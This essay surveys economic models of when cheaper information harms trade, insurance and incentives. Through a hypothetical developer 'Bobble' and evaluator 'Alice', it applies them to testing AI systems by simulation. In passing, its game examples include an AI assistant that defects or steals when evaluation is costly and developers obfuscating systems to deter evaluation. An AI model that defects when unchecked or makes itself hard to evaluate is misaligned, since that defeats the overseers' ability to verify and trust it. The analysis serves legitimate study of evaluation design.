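Two farmers know that one of them will harvest 100 units of corn and the other nothing, and each is equally likely to get the corn. Each farmer's utility is the square root of the amount of corn received, so both are averse to risk, and 100 units give a utility of 10. If they agree to pool their harvests and split them equally, each is sure of 50 units and a utility of about 7.07.

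If a free forecast names the lucky farmer before they have signed anything, that farmer keeps the corn. The harvest is unchanged, but the farmers can no longer insure each other. Before the forecast arrives, each farmer's expected utility is therefore only (10 + 0)/2 = 5. Because 25 units for certain also give a utility of 5, each farmer would give up as many as 25 of their 50 pooled units to stop the forecast.

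Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, showed that a community of risk-averse people would pay an informed outsider to keep such news quiet until they had traded. He also explained why people may still spend heavily to get it. In his main example, everyone has 100 units of corn this year and will have either 200 or 80 next year, and they can trade separate claims on next year's corn for each outcome. Someone who alone learns which outcome is coming can sell the claims that will turn out worthless and buy more of the others. On the paper's figures, this is worth as much to that person as 40 per cent more corn in both years. If everyone learns the news at once, prices adjust and they all consume exactly what they would have consumed anyway. Each member would therefore pay a good deal to have the news first, even though it has no value to the community.

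Differences of opinion add to the waste. Hirshleifer imagines a horse race that costs $100 to run, where knowing which horse is fastest is worth $5 to society. An owner who is convinced of winning expects to make $90 from bets, which is too little for one owner to pay for the race. But several equally convinced owners will share the cost and run it.

The farmers cannot save their agreement by choosing not to look at the forecast if either can secretly buy it before signing. The buyer can sign after bad news and refuse after good news, for an expected utility of 8.54 before paying for the forecast. Buying is better than the 7.07 each expects when both sign blind, as long as the forecast costs less than about 22 units of corn. If one farmer buys it, the partner who signs blind gives away half of every good harvest, receives nothing after a bad one, and expects only 3.54. A fall in the price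 from 30 to 20 units therefore prevents an agreement that both farmers want.

This danger arises wherever people share a risk and the information would show who will win and who will lose without increasing the total they have to share. The farmers can avoid it by signing a binding insurance contract before anyone can buy the forecast. Even a free forecast then does no harm. Hirshleifer likewise finds that public news causes no such loss once people have traded to the positions they want. The contract has to bind both sides, because a lucky farmer will leave the pool if he can.

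### Buyers who inspect before they pay

Ignorance can also make a sale possible. A seller needs cash today and owns an asset that will pay 100 with probability 0.9 and nothing otherwise. Neither the seller nor the buyer knows which it will be, and the asset sells for its expected payoff of 90. Inspecting the asset first would save the buyer from paying 90 for nothing one time in ten, so inspection is worth 9 to the buyer.

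If inspection costs less than 9, the buyer and seller can no longer trade at that price without inspection. At a cost of 5, for example, the buyer inspects, buys only if the asset is good, and expects to gain 0.9 × 10 − 5 = 4. The seller expects 81 instead of 90. The buyer gains 4 of the 9 the seller loses, and the inspection uses up the other 5.

*Ignorance, Debt and Financial Crises* (Dang, Gorton and Holmström, 2020) studies this problem in a model where a bank raises cash using a loan it has made as collateral, and the lender can investigate that collateral at a fixed cost. The bank can either sell a smaller claim, so that inspection isn't worth the cost, or accept inspection and the risk that the sale falls through.

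To see what each response costs, suppose that every unit of cash up to 90 is worth 10 per cent more to the seller today than later. Selling the whole asset uninspected then creates a gain of 9. A buyer who pays a price *p* for a claim on this asset has a one in ten chance of losing *p*, and so inspects if *p*/10 is more than the inspection cost *c*. The seller can therefore raise at most 10*c* without inspection. If the seller accepts inspection, it raises 90 nine times in ten, but it must leave the buyer enough profit to cover *c*.

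| Inspection cost | Seller's better response | Cash raised today | Gain from trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 or more | sells the whole asset uninspected | 90 | 9.0 |
| 6 | sells two thirds of it uninspected | 60 | 6.0 |
| 4 | accepts inspection | 90, nine times in ten | 4.1 |
| 2 | accepts inspection | 90, nine times in ten | 6.1 |
| 0 | accepts inspection | 90, nine times in ten | 8.1 |

Cutting the cost of inspection from 9 to 4 eliminates more than half of the gain. Further cuts restore most of it, but never all, because even free inspection stops the seller from raising cash on an asset that turns out to be bad. If the seller values cash today more highly, accepting inspection becomes attractive at a higher inspection cost. Dang and colleagues reach the same conclusion in their model.

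Buyers can start investigating an asset even when the cost of investigation stays the same. In a numerical example from Dang and colleagues, a bank needs to raise 0.3, and investigating its collateral costs only 0.001. In good times the collateral is worth 1 and the bank raises the full 0.3. After bad public news, the collateral is still worth 0.68, more than twice what the bank needs, but the bank can raise only 0.244 without triggering an investigation. After worse news, the collateral is worth 0.4 and the bank raises 0.04. The news makes investigation more valuable, which has the same effect as making it cheaper. Publishing partial information about an asset can therefore reduce trade if it gives buyers a reason to find out the rest.

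The warning sign is that trading falls proportionally more than the asset's value. *The Information View of Financial Crises* (Dang, Gorton and Holmström, 2020) reviews evidence on whether debt markets adjust to shocks this way, with lenders lending less and demanding more collateral instead of changing the price.

One remedy is to change what the seller offers. Dang and colleagues prove that, among all claims on an asset with the same expected payoff, debt gives the buyer the least reason to investigate. If an asset will be worth between 50 and 150, a share in it is worth investigating, but a promise to pay 50 is always safe. They also observe that an infinitely high cost of information would be best for the trade, which helps to explain why a bank might choose to be opaque. That conclusion depends on the model's assumption that nobody can improve the asset by being more careful, so an inspection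 only determines who bears a loss.

### Learning that is almost free

A buyer often has to investigate before the seller names a price, as a car owner does before a mechanic gives a quote. *Learning Before Trading* (Ravid, Roesler and Szentes, 2021) models a seller who makes one take-it-or-leave-it offer without seeing what the buyer has learned or how hard she tried to learn it. The buyer can get any kind of information about what the product is worth to her, and more information always costs more.

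In their main example, the product is equally likely to be worth any amount from 0 to 1 to the buyer, and costs nothing to make. If she knows its value exactly, the seller charges 0.5 and sells half the time, so his expected payoff is 0.25 and hers is 0.125. Ravid and colleagues prove that if learning the value has a cost, then as that cost approaches zero, the price approaches about 0.715, the seller's payoff about 0.2 and the buyer's about 0.04. Both therefore do worse than when she knows the value exactly. Several equilibria are possible when learning is free, and this limit is the worst of them for both sides.

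This happens because the buyer and seller anticipate each other. If the seller always charged the same price, the buyer would need to learn only whether the product was worth more than that to her. Knowing this, the seller would set the price at the product's average value to a buyer with good news, or to one with bad news. Either way, the buyer would gain nothing from her research, so she would not pay for it. An equilibrium with learning therefore requires the seller to vary the price unpredictably, which he will do only if every price in the range brings the same revenue. Only one pattern of buyer estimates makes that true, and it leaves her ignorant of much that she could have learned at little cost. She remains ignorant even as the cost of learning approaches zero and the price settles toward a single value.

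The theorem by Ravid and colleagues covers the limit as the cost of learning approaches zero, so it does not show that every reduction in the cost does harm. In the worked example, the cost of learning is a number κ times the variance of the buyer's estimate. The payoffs at intermediate costs follow from the equilibrium strategies described in their paper.

| Buyer's learning | Price | Seller's payoff | Buyer's payoff |
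|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible | 0.5 | 0.500 | 0 |
| κ = 1 | varies from 0.23 to 0.73 | 0.233 | 0.071 |
| κ = 0.75 | varies from 0.20 to 0.87 | 0.204 | 0.066 |
| κ close to 0 | about 0.715 | 0.204 | 0.041 |
| Free, and she learns everything | 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.125 |

The buyer gains when learning becomes possible, but loses when its cost falls below κ = 1. The seller loses from both changes. Total welfare is highest when the buyer cannot learn, because every sale is worth making if production is free. It is lowest when learning is nearly free.

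The damage can be worse if production is expensive. Suppose that the product costs 0.6 to make, which is more than its average value to the buyer. If she knew its value, the seller would charge 0.8 and sell one time in five, giving the seller an average payoff of 0.04 and the buyer 0.02. Ravid and colleagues show that if she has to pay even a tiny amount to learn the value, she learns nothing and no trade takes place.

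The result for both parties requires a technical condition on the distribution of possible values. Without it, the seller still gets the lowest profit of any free-learning equilibrium, but the buyer may not do as badly. The model also gives the seller all the bargaining power. Within those limits, the result is a reason not to treat a very low evaluation cost as zero. Evaluation costs include the time and attention needed to digest a free report.

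An evaluator is exposed to this problem if it must investigate before the other side names its terms and the other side cannot tell how much it has learned. The problem would be solved if the buyer were given the information and the seller knew she had it, or if the seller had to post a binding price first. With a posted price of 0.5 and almost free learning, the buyer would find out whether the product was worth more than 0.5 to her, and the payoffs would be close to 0.25 for the seller and 0.125 for the buyer.

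### Supervisors who know too much

Cheap information can also weaken the effort of the person under evaluation. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, consider a principal, such as a company's owner, and an agent who looks for promising projects on her behalf. The agent becomes informed with probability *e*, and the principal with probability *E*. If she is informed, she picks her own favourite project, worth *B* to her. If only he is informed, she approves his favourite, which is worth *b* to him. Their interests overlap in part, so on average her favourite gives him β*b* and his gives her α*B*. If neither is informed, they do nothing. After the costs of learning, *g*, their payoffs are

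$$u_P = EB + (1-E)\,e\,\alpha B - g_P(E), \qquad u_A = E\beta b + (1-E)\,e\,b - g_A(e).$$

His research matters only if she hasn't done her own, so he does less when he expects her to do more. In a numerical example, *B* and *b* are both 100, and α and β are both 0.6. His cost of learning is 50*e*² and hers is *kE*²/2, where a lower *k* makes learning less costly for her. His best choice is then *e* = 1 − *E*.

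| Principal's cost factor *k* | Principal informed | Agent informed | Principal's payoff | Agent's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| too high to learn | 0% | 100% | 60.0 | 50.0 |
| 260 | 20% | 80% | 53.2 | 44.0 |
| 160 | 40% | 60% | 48.8 | 42.0 |
| 120 | 67% | 33% | 46.7 | 45.6 |
| 100 | 100% | 0% | 50.0 | 60.0 |
| 50 | 100% | 0% | 75.0 | 60.0 |

Both the principal and the agent lose as *k* falls to 160. The principal does better than in complete ignorance only if *k* is below 80, when she does all the work herself. At higher values of *k*, she cannot avoid the loss by promising to respect the agent's judgment, because she will choose another project once she knows it suits her better.

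She can solve the problem by giving him the right to decide. When *k* is 160 and she cannot overrule him, he becomes informed for certain, she does no research, and the payoffs return to 60 and 50. Her cost of information stays the same. A manager can recognise this case when subordinates propose less and volunteer less information. Aghion and Tirole show that a subordinate may hide information that would make the principal's own research easier, if their interests differ enough and he expects her to overrule him.

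A supervisor who knows more may also become too forgiving. *Arm's Length Relationships* (Crémer, 1995) shows that cheaper information about an agent's performance can make it harder for a principal to commit to threats, which weakens the agent's incentives. In a simple example, half of all managers are able. An able manager who works hard succeeds eight times in ten, and everyone else fails. Success is worth 40 to the owner. Next year, an able manager will be worth 20 to her, an unable one nothing and a replacement 10. Hard work costs the manager 10, and keeping the job is worth 30.

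If the owner can't find out why a manager failed, she dismisses everyone who fails, because only one failure in six comes from an able manager. Able managers work hard because doing so gives them an 80 per cent chance of keeping a job worth 30. The owner expects 16 from this year's successes and 14 from next year's staff, or 30 in total.

Now suppose she can investigate a failure and learn whether the manager is able. This is worth 10/6, or about 1.67, to her, so if an investigation costs 1, she investigates every failure and keeps the able managers. They can then stop working without risking their jobs, so they do. She gets nothing this year and 15 from next year's better selection of staff, less 1 for the investigation. Her payoff has fallen from 30 to 14, although each investigation looked worthwhile when she ordered it. Able managers gain because they keep their jobs without the effort,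 but their gain is smaller than her loss.

The working arrangement survives if an investigation costs more than 1.67. But at costs up to 5, managers may already have stopped working, which gives the owner good reason to keep investigating. An automatic rule that dismisses anyone who fails would restore managers' effort at any cost of information, provided the owner could not make exceptions, but it would also dismiss some able managers who were merely unlucky. *Arm's length relationships without moral hazard* (Crémer, 2009) shows that restricting what a principal learns can also strengthen an agent's incentives to reveal private information.

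### Controls that signal distrust

These models include only material incentives, but people may also resent being checked because of what it implies about them. In *Distrust*, Falk and Kosfeld (2004) ran an experiment in which a principal could either rule out an agent's most selfish choices or leave the agent free. Most principals left the agent free, and they earned more on average than those who imposed the restriction, because most agents responded to it by doing less for the principal.

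How much this matters depends on the size of the reaction and on how many agents would have behaved badly. Suppose selfish agents contribute nothing unless a rule forces them to contribute 10, and fair-minded agents contribute 30 if the principal trusts them. If the rule offends fair-minded agents so much that they contribute only 15, it raises total contributions only when more than 60 per cent of agents are selfish. If they still contribute 27, it raises the total when more than about 23 per cent are selfish.

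Later experiments point towards the smaller reaction. In *Hidden Costs of Control*, Ploner, Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer (2010) repeated the low and medium levels of restriction three times, with 364 subjects in all. Their results largely conflicted with the original. Agents reduced their contributions under control, but mostly by a small amount, and the relationships that developed involved little trust. The reaction may also differ between populations. Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer (2020) compare older and younger people from East and West Germany to separate the effect of living under a coercive political system from ordinary differences between generations.

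These experiments are indirect evidence about evaluation, because the principal in them limits what the agent can do and learns nothing new. An inspection that applies to everyone need not express distrust of anyone, so an analyst should not assume that people will resent it. Any resentment is easiest to detect in work that no contract can specify, such as voluntary help. If such work declines after an organisation introduces a check, an obvious remedy is to apply the check only to the few actions that could do serious damage.

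### Where cheap information does good

This does not justify keeping evaluation expensive in general. Aghion and Tirole contrast their model with ordinary monitoring, in which both sides know beforehand what counts as wrong, as when a taxpayer cheats, a manager embezzles, or a borrower falsely claims to be unable to pay. More checking then unambiguously improves behaviour, because the agent is choosing whether to break a known rule. Bobble's assistant is in this position, and its defections fall proportionally as the cost of simulation falls.

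Whether information should be cheap depends on what people use it for. Dang and colleagues contrast their results with a 1979 model by Robert Townsend, in which a lender pays to check whether a borrower who claims to be bankrupt really is. The best cost of information in that model is zero, because checking supports the loan by making lying pointless. Investigation before a sale, however, lets one side avoid the bad assets at the other's expense.

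Information can also help people find the right partner or task. Suppose there are two workers and two jobs. A worker in the right job earns 10 and one in the wrong job earns 4, but nobody knows who suits which. If they divide the jobs at random, each expects to earn 7. An aptitude test that reveals the right assignment raises both workers' earnings to 10, so it is worth buying if it costs less than 6 in total. Neither worker has any reason to resist or react badly, because the same assignment is best for both.

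This agreement is the core of a condition in Bassan, Gossner and colleagues' 2003 paper on the positive value of information. If, with the better information, one attainable outcome is at least as good for every player as any other, then some equilibrium produces that outcome, and it is at least as good for all of them as any equilibrium with less information. The workers meet this condition, but the farmers do not, because after the forecast one of them prefers to share the corn and the other prefers to keep it. The condition guarantees only that the good equilibrium exists, so the players may still settle on another.

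When only one player's information improves, Neyman's guarantee covers that player but no one else. A farmer who secretly obtains a free forecast gains, but the partner's welfare falls from 7.07 to 3.54.

Even when the farmers' condition fails, information may do more good than harm. Hirshleifer finds that public news has social value once people can change what they produce in response. This benefit may be larger or smaller than the harm from the extra risk.

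### Limiting how the evaluator may use what it learns

Suppose the forecast also tells the two farmers which field to tend, which raises the total harvest from 100 to 110. If it arrives before they have agreed to pool, each expects a utility of only 5.24. If the forecast is so expensive that nobody buys it, they still pool and each gets 7.07. If it is free and they have a binding agreement to share, each gets 55 units, for a utility of 7.42. A high price therefore preserves the insurance but loses the extra harvest, while a binding agreement preserves both.

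The same approach works in the other cases. A buyer who commits to pay 90 before inspecting, with no right to withdraw, has no reason to pay for an inspection, and the seller raises all the cash it needs. A principal who gives up the right to overrule her agent gets his full effort, even though she could still get information cheaply. In each case, the evaluator gives up one use of the information.

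The restriction has to fit the mechanism, however. If Alice had to trust Bobble's assistant whatever the simulation showed, Bobble would always have it steal, and the simulation would be useless to her. She needs the right to refuse the assistant after a bad result, whereas the buyer of the asset has to give up the equivalent right. The cases differ because Bobble can change what Alice will find by supplying an honest assistant, but the seller cannot make a worthless asset pay.

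A complete ban on using information can also be too strict. Aghion and Tirole describe an intermediate arrangement, in which the agent can start a project without approval and the principal can stop it later at a cost. If stopping it costs 50, the principal will stop it when her own choice would gain her 80, but not when it would gain her 20. This preserves most of the agent's incentive to take initiative while giving the principal some protection against serious mistakes.

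Such limits are hard to enforce when nobody can see who has looked. Pavan, Sundaresan and Vives (2026), in *(In)efficiency in Information Acquisition and Aggregation through Prices*, study financial traders who may buy too much or too little private information. They show that, in general, no policy based only on prices and on how much each trader trades can correct both the spending on information and the trading. A policy can correct both if the authorities can verify what information the traders have acquired. A rule about the use of evaluations will likewise work better with a record of who evaluated what, and when. Without one, an evaluator can break the rule and deny having looked, and a higher evaluation cost may be the only protection left.

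## Modelling the cost as the developer's choice

A developer that gains from a high or low evaluation cost has a reason to push the cost in that direction. The simulation models leave out this incentive because they treat *c* as a number that neither player controls, although Kovařík and colleagues acknowledge in their 2024 paper that a developer might influence it. In their 2023 paper, they leave how to tailor the cost to a particular game for future work.

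### Adding a stage before the game

Suppose the cost starts at some level set by the technology. The developer moves first and can lower it (for example, by writing documentation) or raise it (for example, by scrambling the code). Each unit of change costs the developer 0.5. The evaluator sees the new cost, and the two then play the simulation game. Neither paper contains this first stage, so the results below are new calculations from the payoffs and equilibria already derived. They assume that the players reach the developer's favourite equilibrium when there are several.

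The developer reasons backwards, working out what it would earn at each cost, subtracting the spending needed to get there, and picking the cost with the highest net payoff. Kovařík and colleagues note that a developer free to choose the cost would be indifferent between all values in the same interval, because its payoff is constant between breakpoints. But when changing the cost requires spending, the developer either leaves it alone or moves it just far enough to enter a better interval, so an analyst only has to compare the starting point with the breakpoints.

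In the trust game with payoffs of 25, Bobble earns 25 if the cost of evaluation is below 20 and nothing if it is above 20. If the cost starts at 30, Bobble spends 5 to bring it just under 20 and keeps 20. Alice gets almost nothing, because at that cost she barely prefers dealing with Bobble to walking out, so total welfare is about 20. If Bobble reduced the cost to zero, it would spend another 10 and Alice would gain 25, for a total of 35. Each further unit of reduction would be worth 1.25 to Alice and require only 0.5 in spending, but Bobble would get none of the benefit.

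The risk that Alice walks out gives Bobble some reason to lower the cost of evaluation further. At a cost of 20, she simulates only if she thinks cooperation is more than 80 per cent likely, while at a cost of 5 she needs only 20 per cent. Seeing Bobble spend the money may itself reassure her. Bobble would not pay 5 to make evaluation cheaper if it expected her to leave, so she can infer that it expects her to stay. This inference, which game theorists call *forward induction*, makes the walk-out equilibrium less plausible, but Alice cannot tell from it whether Bobble will cooperate on this occasion.

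In the Joint Project, the developer's obfuscation helps both sides. At a cost of 40, the evaluator gets 40 and the developer gets 0, because the evaluator can afford to buy the password and the developer usually refuses the deal. If the developer spends 30.5 on protecting the password and raises the cost to 101, the evaluator gets 100 and the developer gets 69.5 after its spending. Raising the cost only to 90 would be worse for the developer than doing nothing, because it would lose what it spent and the evaluator would collect the whole benefit. The evaluator should welcome the obfuscation here, and would even gain by contributing to it.

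The Commitment Game reverses the usual roles, because the developer wants the cost of evaluation to be low and the evaluator wants it to be high. Suppose the cost starts at 1, where the only equilibrium gives the evaluator 2 and the developer 1. The developer can spend a sixth of a unit to lower the cost to just under 2/3, which makes its favourite equilibrium possible. If that equilibrium is played, the developer nets 1.83, the evaluator gets only 0.67, and total welfare falls from 3 to 2.5, so an offer of easy access can leave the evaluator worse off. Since the old equilibrium also survives, the developer may lower the cost further so that the evaluator will evaluate even when it has less doubt. Lowering it to 0.1 would take 0.45 in total and still leave the developer better off than before.

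In unfair guessing with ten numbers, the developer spends money to secure a transfer from the evaluator. If simulation costs 0.1, the payoffs are 0.9 for the evaluator and −1 for the developer. The developer can spend 0.85 to raise that cost to just over 1.8, which deters simulation and changes the payoffs to −0.8 and −0.05. The developer gains 0.95, the evaluator loses 1.7, and total welfare falls from −0.1 to −0.85. If simulation had initially cost 1, the developer would have needed to spend only 0.4 to deter it, which is less than the simulation cost avoided, so total welfare would have risen. With these numbers, obfuscation raises total welfare whenever the starting cost is between 0.6 and 1.8, although nothing of value is produced with or without it.

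The table gives each side's preferred cost before any spending to change it.

| Game | Developer prefers | Evaluator prefers | Total welfare is highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game | anything below 20 | as low as possible | as low as possible |
| Joint Project | above 100 | above 100 | above 100 |
| Commitment Game | below 2/3 | above 2/3 | above 2/3 |
| Unfair guessing | above 1.8 | as low as possible | at zero or above 1.8 |
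| Combined game | 100 to 180 | just above 100 | just above 100 |

In the combined game, the evaluator's payoff depends on the starting cost. The developer earns 75 at any cost between 100 and 180, so it stops changing the cost once it reaches that range. If the cost starts at 50, the developer raises it to just over 100, where the evaluator gets almost 100. If the cost starts at 200, the developer lowers it to 180, where the evaluator gets nothing.

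### Firms that waste their customers' time

Economists have studied evaluation costs chosen by the party being evaluated mainly in markets, where buyers evaluate sellers. In *A search cost model of obfuscation*, Ellison and Wolitzky (2012) ask why a single firm would want to make its own price hard to find. If all firms do this, shoppers compare fewer offers and prices rise. That explains why firms would like to agree to hide their prices, but not why one would do so without an agreement.

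In the model, several firms sell the same product. Some shoppers see every price without effort. The others must visit firms one at a time, and each firm secretly chooses how long a visit takes. The key assumption is that each additional minute of shopping is more unpleasant than the last, even if only slightly.

To illustrate their formulas with numbers, suppose two firms sell a product that is worth 100 to every shopper and costs nothing to make. Half the shoppers see both prices. Each firm randomises its price, since a low price wins these shoppers and a high price earns more from the rest. The highest price a firm charges is the one at which a shopper who has seen only that price is indifferent between buying and visiting the other firm. If a visit takes time and effort worth 9 and firms cannot obfuscate, that price is 20.

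If one firm charges slightly more than 20 and also makes the visit slightly longer, its visitors are a little more tired, so they accept the higher price instead of starting again elsewhere. Every firm can do this, and the process stops only when the highest price reaches 100, the most that anyone will pay. A shopper who faces that price will stay only if another visit would cost about 45.

| | Obfuscation impossible | Obfuscation possible |
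|---|---|---|
| Highest price | 20 | 100 |
| Average price for a shopper who visits one firm | 11 | 55 |
| Average price for a shopper who sees both | 9 | 45 |
| Each firm's profit, per shopper in the market | 5 | 25 |

All firms gain, including any that are quick to deal with, because their rivals' delays keep customers from comparing prices. All shoppers lose, even those who see both prices, who lose 36 each although obfuscation doesn't affect them directly. If tiredness grows only slightly, shoppers who visit one firm are left with close to nothing after an average price of 55 and a visit cost of almost 45.

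In this model, better search tools do not lower prices if obfuscation costs the firm nothing. When technology shortens the unavoidable part of a visit, the distribution of prices stays the same and firms can add back the time saved. Ellison and Wolitzky find that the range of possible outcomes for slower shoppers still improves, so the tools may still help them. When obfuscation is expensive, the firms with the lowest prices do none of it, and the highest price stays below the monopoly level if the unavoidable time alone would not stop shoppers from looking further. Ellison and Wolitzky consider this case more realistic because earlier research on online retailers found that search still worked fairly well for at least some customers.

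A second version of their model doesn't assume that shoppers get tired. Shoppers don't know how long it normally takes to get a price, so they judge from their first visit. A homeowner who spends a whole afternoon with one building contractor will expect the next to take as long. Firms therefore drag out the first visit to discourage shoppers from visiting another firm. Shoppers allow for this, but an unusually quick firm would make them think that searching is easy, so no firm can stop dragging out visits. Firms can waste more time than is needed to keep customers from leaving, which harms shoppers even when it lowers prices.

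*Strategic price complexity in retail financial markets* (Carlin, 2009) uses the complexity of prices instead of time. When firms make their prices more complex, some consumers never learn which offer is best, and the firms gain market power at those consumers' expense. This can explain why identical financial products sell at different prices, and why prices may rise when more firms enter. As Ellison and Wolitzky describe the model, consumers see only something like the average complexity of the market before they decide whether to study the market, so one firm's extra complexity discourages all consumers from looking, not just its own customers.

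*Price complexity and buyer confusion in markets* reports a laboratory test in which sellers chose a price and split it into one, two or three parts. The number of parts didn't affect what buyers paid, but more parts made the total harder to calculate. When a computer played the buyers as Carlin's model describes them, sellers with high prices chose complex pricing more often than sellers with low prices. The evidence for this was weaker with human buyers, so the link between high prices and complexity may depend on how confused buyers behave.

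### When complexity is a sign of quality

A seller may also know whether its product is good, in which case its choice of complexity can reveal information about quality. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Complex* (Asriyan, Foarta and Vanasco, 2023), a designer chooses a product's quality and how hard it is to evaluate. The buyer wants only good products, but the designer earns more from selling a bad one. The buyer sees how complex the product is, but not whether the designer made it complex. The buyer also gets a report on the product's quality, which is wrong more often for complex products.

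Designers of good products can prefer complexity, just as designers of bad ones do. In a simplified example, suppose a buyer gains 1 from a good product and loses 1 from a bad one, compared with buying nothing, and initially thinks the product is 80 per cent likely to be good. If the report on the product is wrong 10 per cent of the time, she buys only after a good report, so even a good product fails to sell one time in ten. If the report is wrong more than 20 per cent of the time, she always buys, because a bad report no longer changes her mind. Both kinds of designer therefore prefer enough complexity to push the error rate above 20 per cent, since a bad report, whether mistaken or accurate, then can't prevent a sale. The buyer's expected gain falls from 0.7 to 0.6.

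If the buyer thinks the product is only 20 per cent likely to be good, the incentives reverse. She buys after a good report if reports are wrong less than 20 per cent of the time, and never buys if the error rate is higher. Both designers now prefer simplicity, the bad one because it can sell its product only if the report is mistaken.

Complexity is therefore a bad sign only when buyers are moderately trusting, since designers then simplify good products and complicate bad ones. When buyers are very trusting or very suspicious, designers make good and bad products equally complex, so buyers learn nothing about quality from complexity. These results hold only if even the simplest product is hard to judge perfectly. Asriyan and colleagues prove that if simplifying guaranteed a perfect report, designers would make only good, simple products.

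The designer also chooses the quality, so trust cannot stay high if most products are bad. In the only kind of equilibrium with any sales, the designer makes good products some of the time. Asriyan and colleagues then ask what happens when circumstances change:

- If buyers need the product more, they become less careful. Quality falls and complexity rises.
- If the designer's interests move close enough to the buyer's, quality rises, and complexity rises too because buyers have more reason to trust the designer.
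- If buyers can more easily find another designer, quality rises and complexity falls.

The last result is the opposite of what Ellison and Wolitzky find, which is that competition leads firms to obfuscate and a monopolist would have no reason to. The results differ because the buyers are trying to learn different things. In their shopping model, a firm gains by making it harder to reach its rivals. In the quality model, complexity affects only what buyers learn about the designer's own product, and a buyer with good alternatives will reject that product if she has doubts. Whether competition will make AI systems easier to evaluate would therefore depend on which kind of difficulty developers can create.

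The second result is a reason not to use complexity as a measure of bad faith. Asriyan and colleagues cite research finding that brokers offered better products in American states that require them to act in their clients' interest. Their model predicts that such laws may also make the products more complex, but nobody had tested this.

### Banks that keep secrets

Opacity can also benefit people who never learn what is hidden. *Banks as Secret Keepers* (Dang, Gorton and colleagues, 2017) considers the problem of Hirshleifer's farmers, whose insurance collapsed when news arrived too early, and adds a bank that can hide the news.

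The following numbers illustrate their model. A firm needs 70 for a project that will pay 100 with probability 0.9 and nothing otherwise. An early saver has 100 and will urgently need 60 next year. If the early saver funds the project, only 30 remains, which is 30 short of that need. A late saver arrives next year with another 100 and can cover the shortfall, but she knows how to tell from the firm's loan file whether the project will fail.

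A bank can hide the file, so that the late saver deposits her money without knowing the outcome. The early saver then withdraws the full 60, and the two share the risk of the project. If the late saver could read the file, she would keep her money whenever the project was going to fail, and the early saver would receive less than 60.

Reading the file would save the late saver 30 one time in ten, so it is worth 3 to her. If reading it costs her at least that much, she won't, and the bank funds the whole project. If it costs less, the bank has to make reading the file less tempting. With these numbers, it lends less and keeps more in safe assets. When a project is profitable enough, the bank instead lends in full and promises the early saver a smaller withdrawal. Alternatively, the firm can sell shares on an open market, where everyone learns the news. It must then pay the early saver extra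 for the risk of having too little money for urgent spending. This extra payment is 4.5 if each missing unit of that spending does 1.5 of additional harm.

| Late saver's cost of finding out | Bank would lend | Firm's loss with a bank | Firm's better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 70 | 0 | bank |
| 2 | 60 | 2.9 | bank |
| 1 | 50 | 5.7 | open market, with a loss of 4.5 |

The firm bears the whole loss, because both savers end up as well off as if they had kept their money at home. Cheaper evaluation therefore harms the firm, which neither evaluates nor keeps the secret. Dang and colleagues conclude that banks will prefer borrowers who are safe, small and hard to understand. A developer can likewise influence the cost of evaluation by choosing what to build, without hiding anything afterwards.

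The argument for secrecy rests on a model in which the bank can tell a worthwhile project from a worthless one, but can't read the details that would show whether a worthwhile project will fail. The bank therefore isn't hiding bad news. A bank that knew its loans were failing and hid this would be closer to the designer of a bad product. Dang and colleagues also leave out bank runs and misconduct by bankers.

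### Modelling decisions that change the answer

The bank and designer cases differ because of when the developer sets the cost. Opacity can let people share a risk if the developer sets the cost before anyone knows how good the system is, but it can conceal a fault if the developer already knows. An analyst who confuses the two cases will either excuse concealment as risk sharing or treat all secrecy as evidence that the developer is hiding a fault.

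The outcome also depends on whether the evaluator sees the cost before deciding to evaluate. In the trust game with a starting cost of 30, suppose Alice learns the cost of a simulation only after ordering it. Bobble's spending can no longer influence her decision, so it spends nothing. Alice expects this and walks out, and total welfare is zero instead of 20. An analyst who wrongly assumes that evaluators can see the cost in advance will overestimate investment in openness. Visibility can reverse other predictions too. In a 2010 model by Wilson, which Ellison and Wolitzky describe, shoppers see which firm is slow before they visit. The slow firm gives up many hurried customers to its rival, which raises its price to exploit them, and both firms profit. The obfuscating firm tends to charge less in Wilson's model, whereas obfuscation goes with high prices in Ellison and Wolitzky's.

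A visible cost may itself signal quality. If the analyst ignores this, the evaluator in the model will hold the same beliefs about a transparent system and an opaque one, even when only bad developers choose opacity. But if the analyst assumes that opacity always means low quality, the analyst will wrongly classify good developers as bad when they choose opacity only to avoid a mistaken report.

The modeller must also decide who pays for simulation and who receives the money. So far Alice has paid an outside programmer. Suppose instead that simulation uses no resources and Bobble charges Alice a fee for access to its sandbox. Bobble collects the fee whether or not its assistant is honest, so the fee doesn't affect that choice, and Alice still simulates five times in six. But Bobble now earns 25 plus five sixths of the fee, so it is no longer indifferent between costs below 20 and sets the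 fee as close to 20 as it can. Alice gets almost nothing, Bobble gets 41.7, and total welfare is 41.7. If the same money paid for a programmer's time, total welfare would be 25. Treating the access fee as wasted resources would therefore understate total welfare and miss Bobble's reason to keep the fee high.

Finally, the developer may be able to set *different costs for different evaluators*. Suppose a developer faces Alice in the trust game and a potential thief in the Joint Project. With a single cost, it can earn either 25 from Alice, at a cost below 20, or 100 from the other partner, at a cost above 100. It will choose the 100, and Alice will walk out. If it can set a low cost for Alice and a high one for the other partner, it earns 125 before any spending. An analyst who assumes a single cost will therefore see a conflict between trust and privacy that the developer could avoid. But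 it would be a mistake to assume separate costs when evaluators can pass on what they learn to a thief, or to a rival who wants to copy the system, because the lowest cost then applies to everyone.

### How a developer's response can cancel a subsidy

A government that wants more evaluation might pay part of the evaluator's bill. This would help Alice if the cost were fixed, but when Bobble chooses the cost, the money may go to Bobble instead.

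In the trust game with a starting cost of 30, Bobble spends 5 to bring the cost down to about 20 when there is no subsidy. If the government pays Alice 8 for each simulation, she will deal with Bobble as long as her share of the cost is below 20, so the full cost can be as high as 28. Bobble then spends 1 instead of 5. Alice pays the same as before and still gets almost nothing, and Bobble's assistant still defects one time in five. She simulates five times in six, so the government spends 6.67 on average. Bobble saves 4 of that, and the other 2.67 is lost because the evaluation is more expensive than it would have been without the subsidy.

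The same public money does more good when payment depends on the full cost. The government could pay Alice only if Bobble keeps that cost at 20 or below, or pay Bobble for each unit it cuts the cost below 20.

| Policy | Full cost | Cost to Alice | Alice's payoff | Bobble's payoff | Total after public spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No subsidy | 20 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20.0 |
| 8 per simulation, no conditions | 28 | 20 | 0 | 24 | 17.3 |
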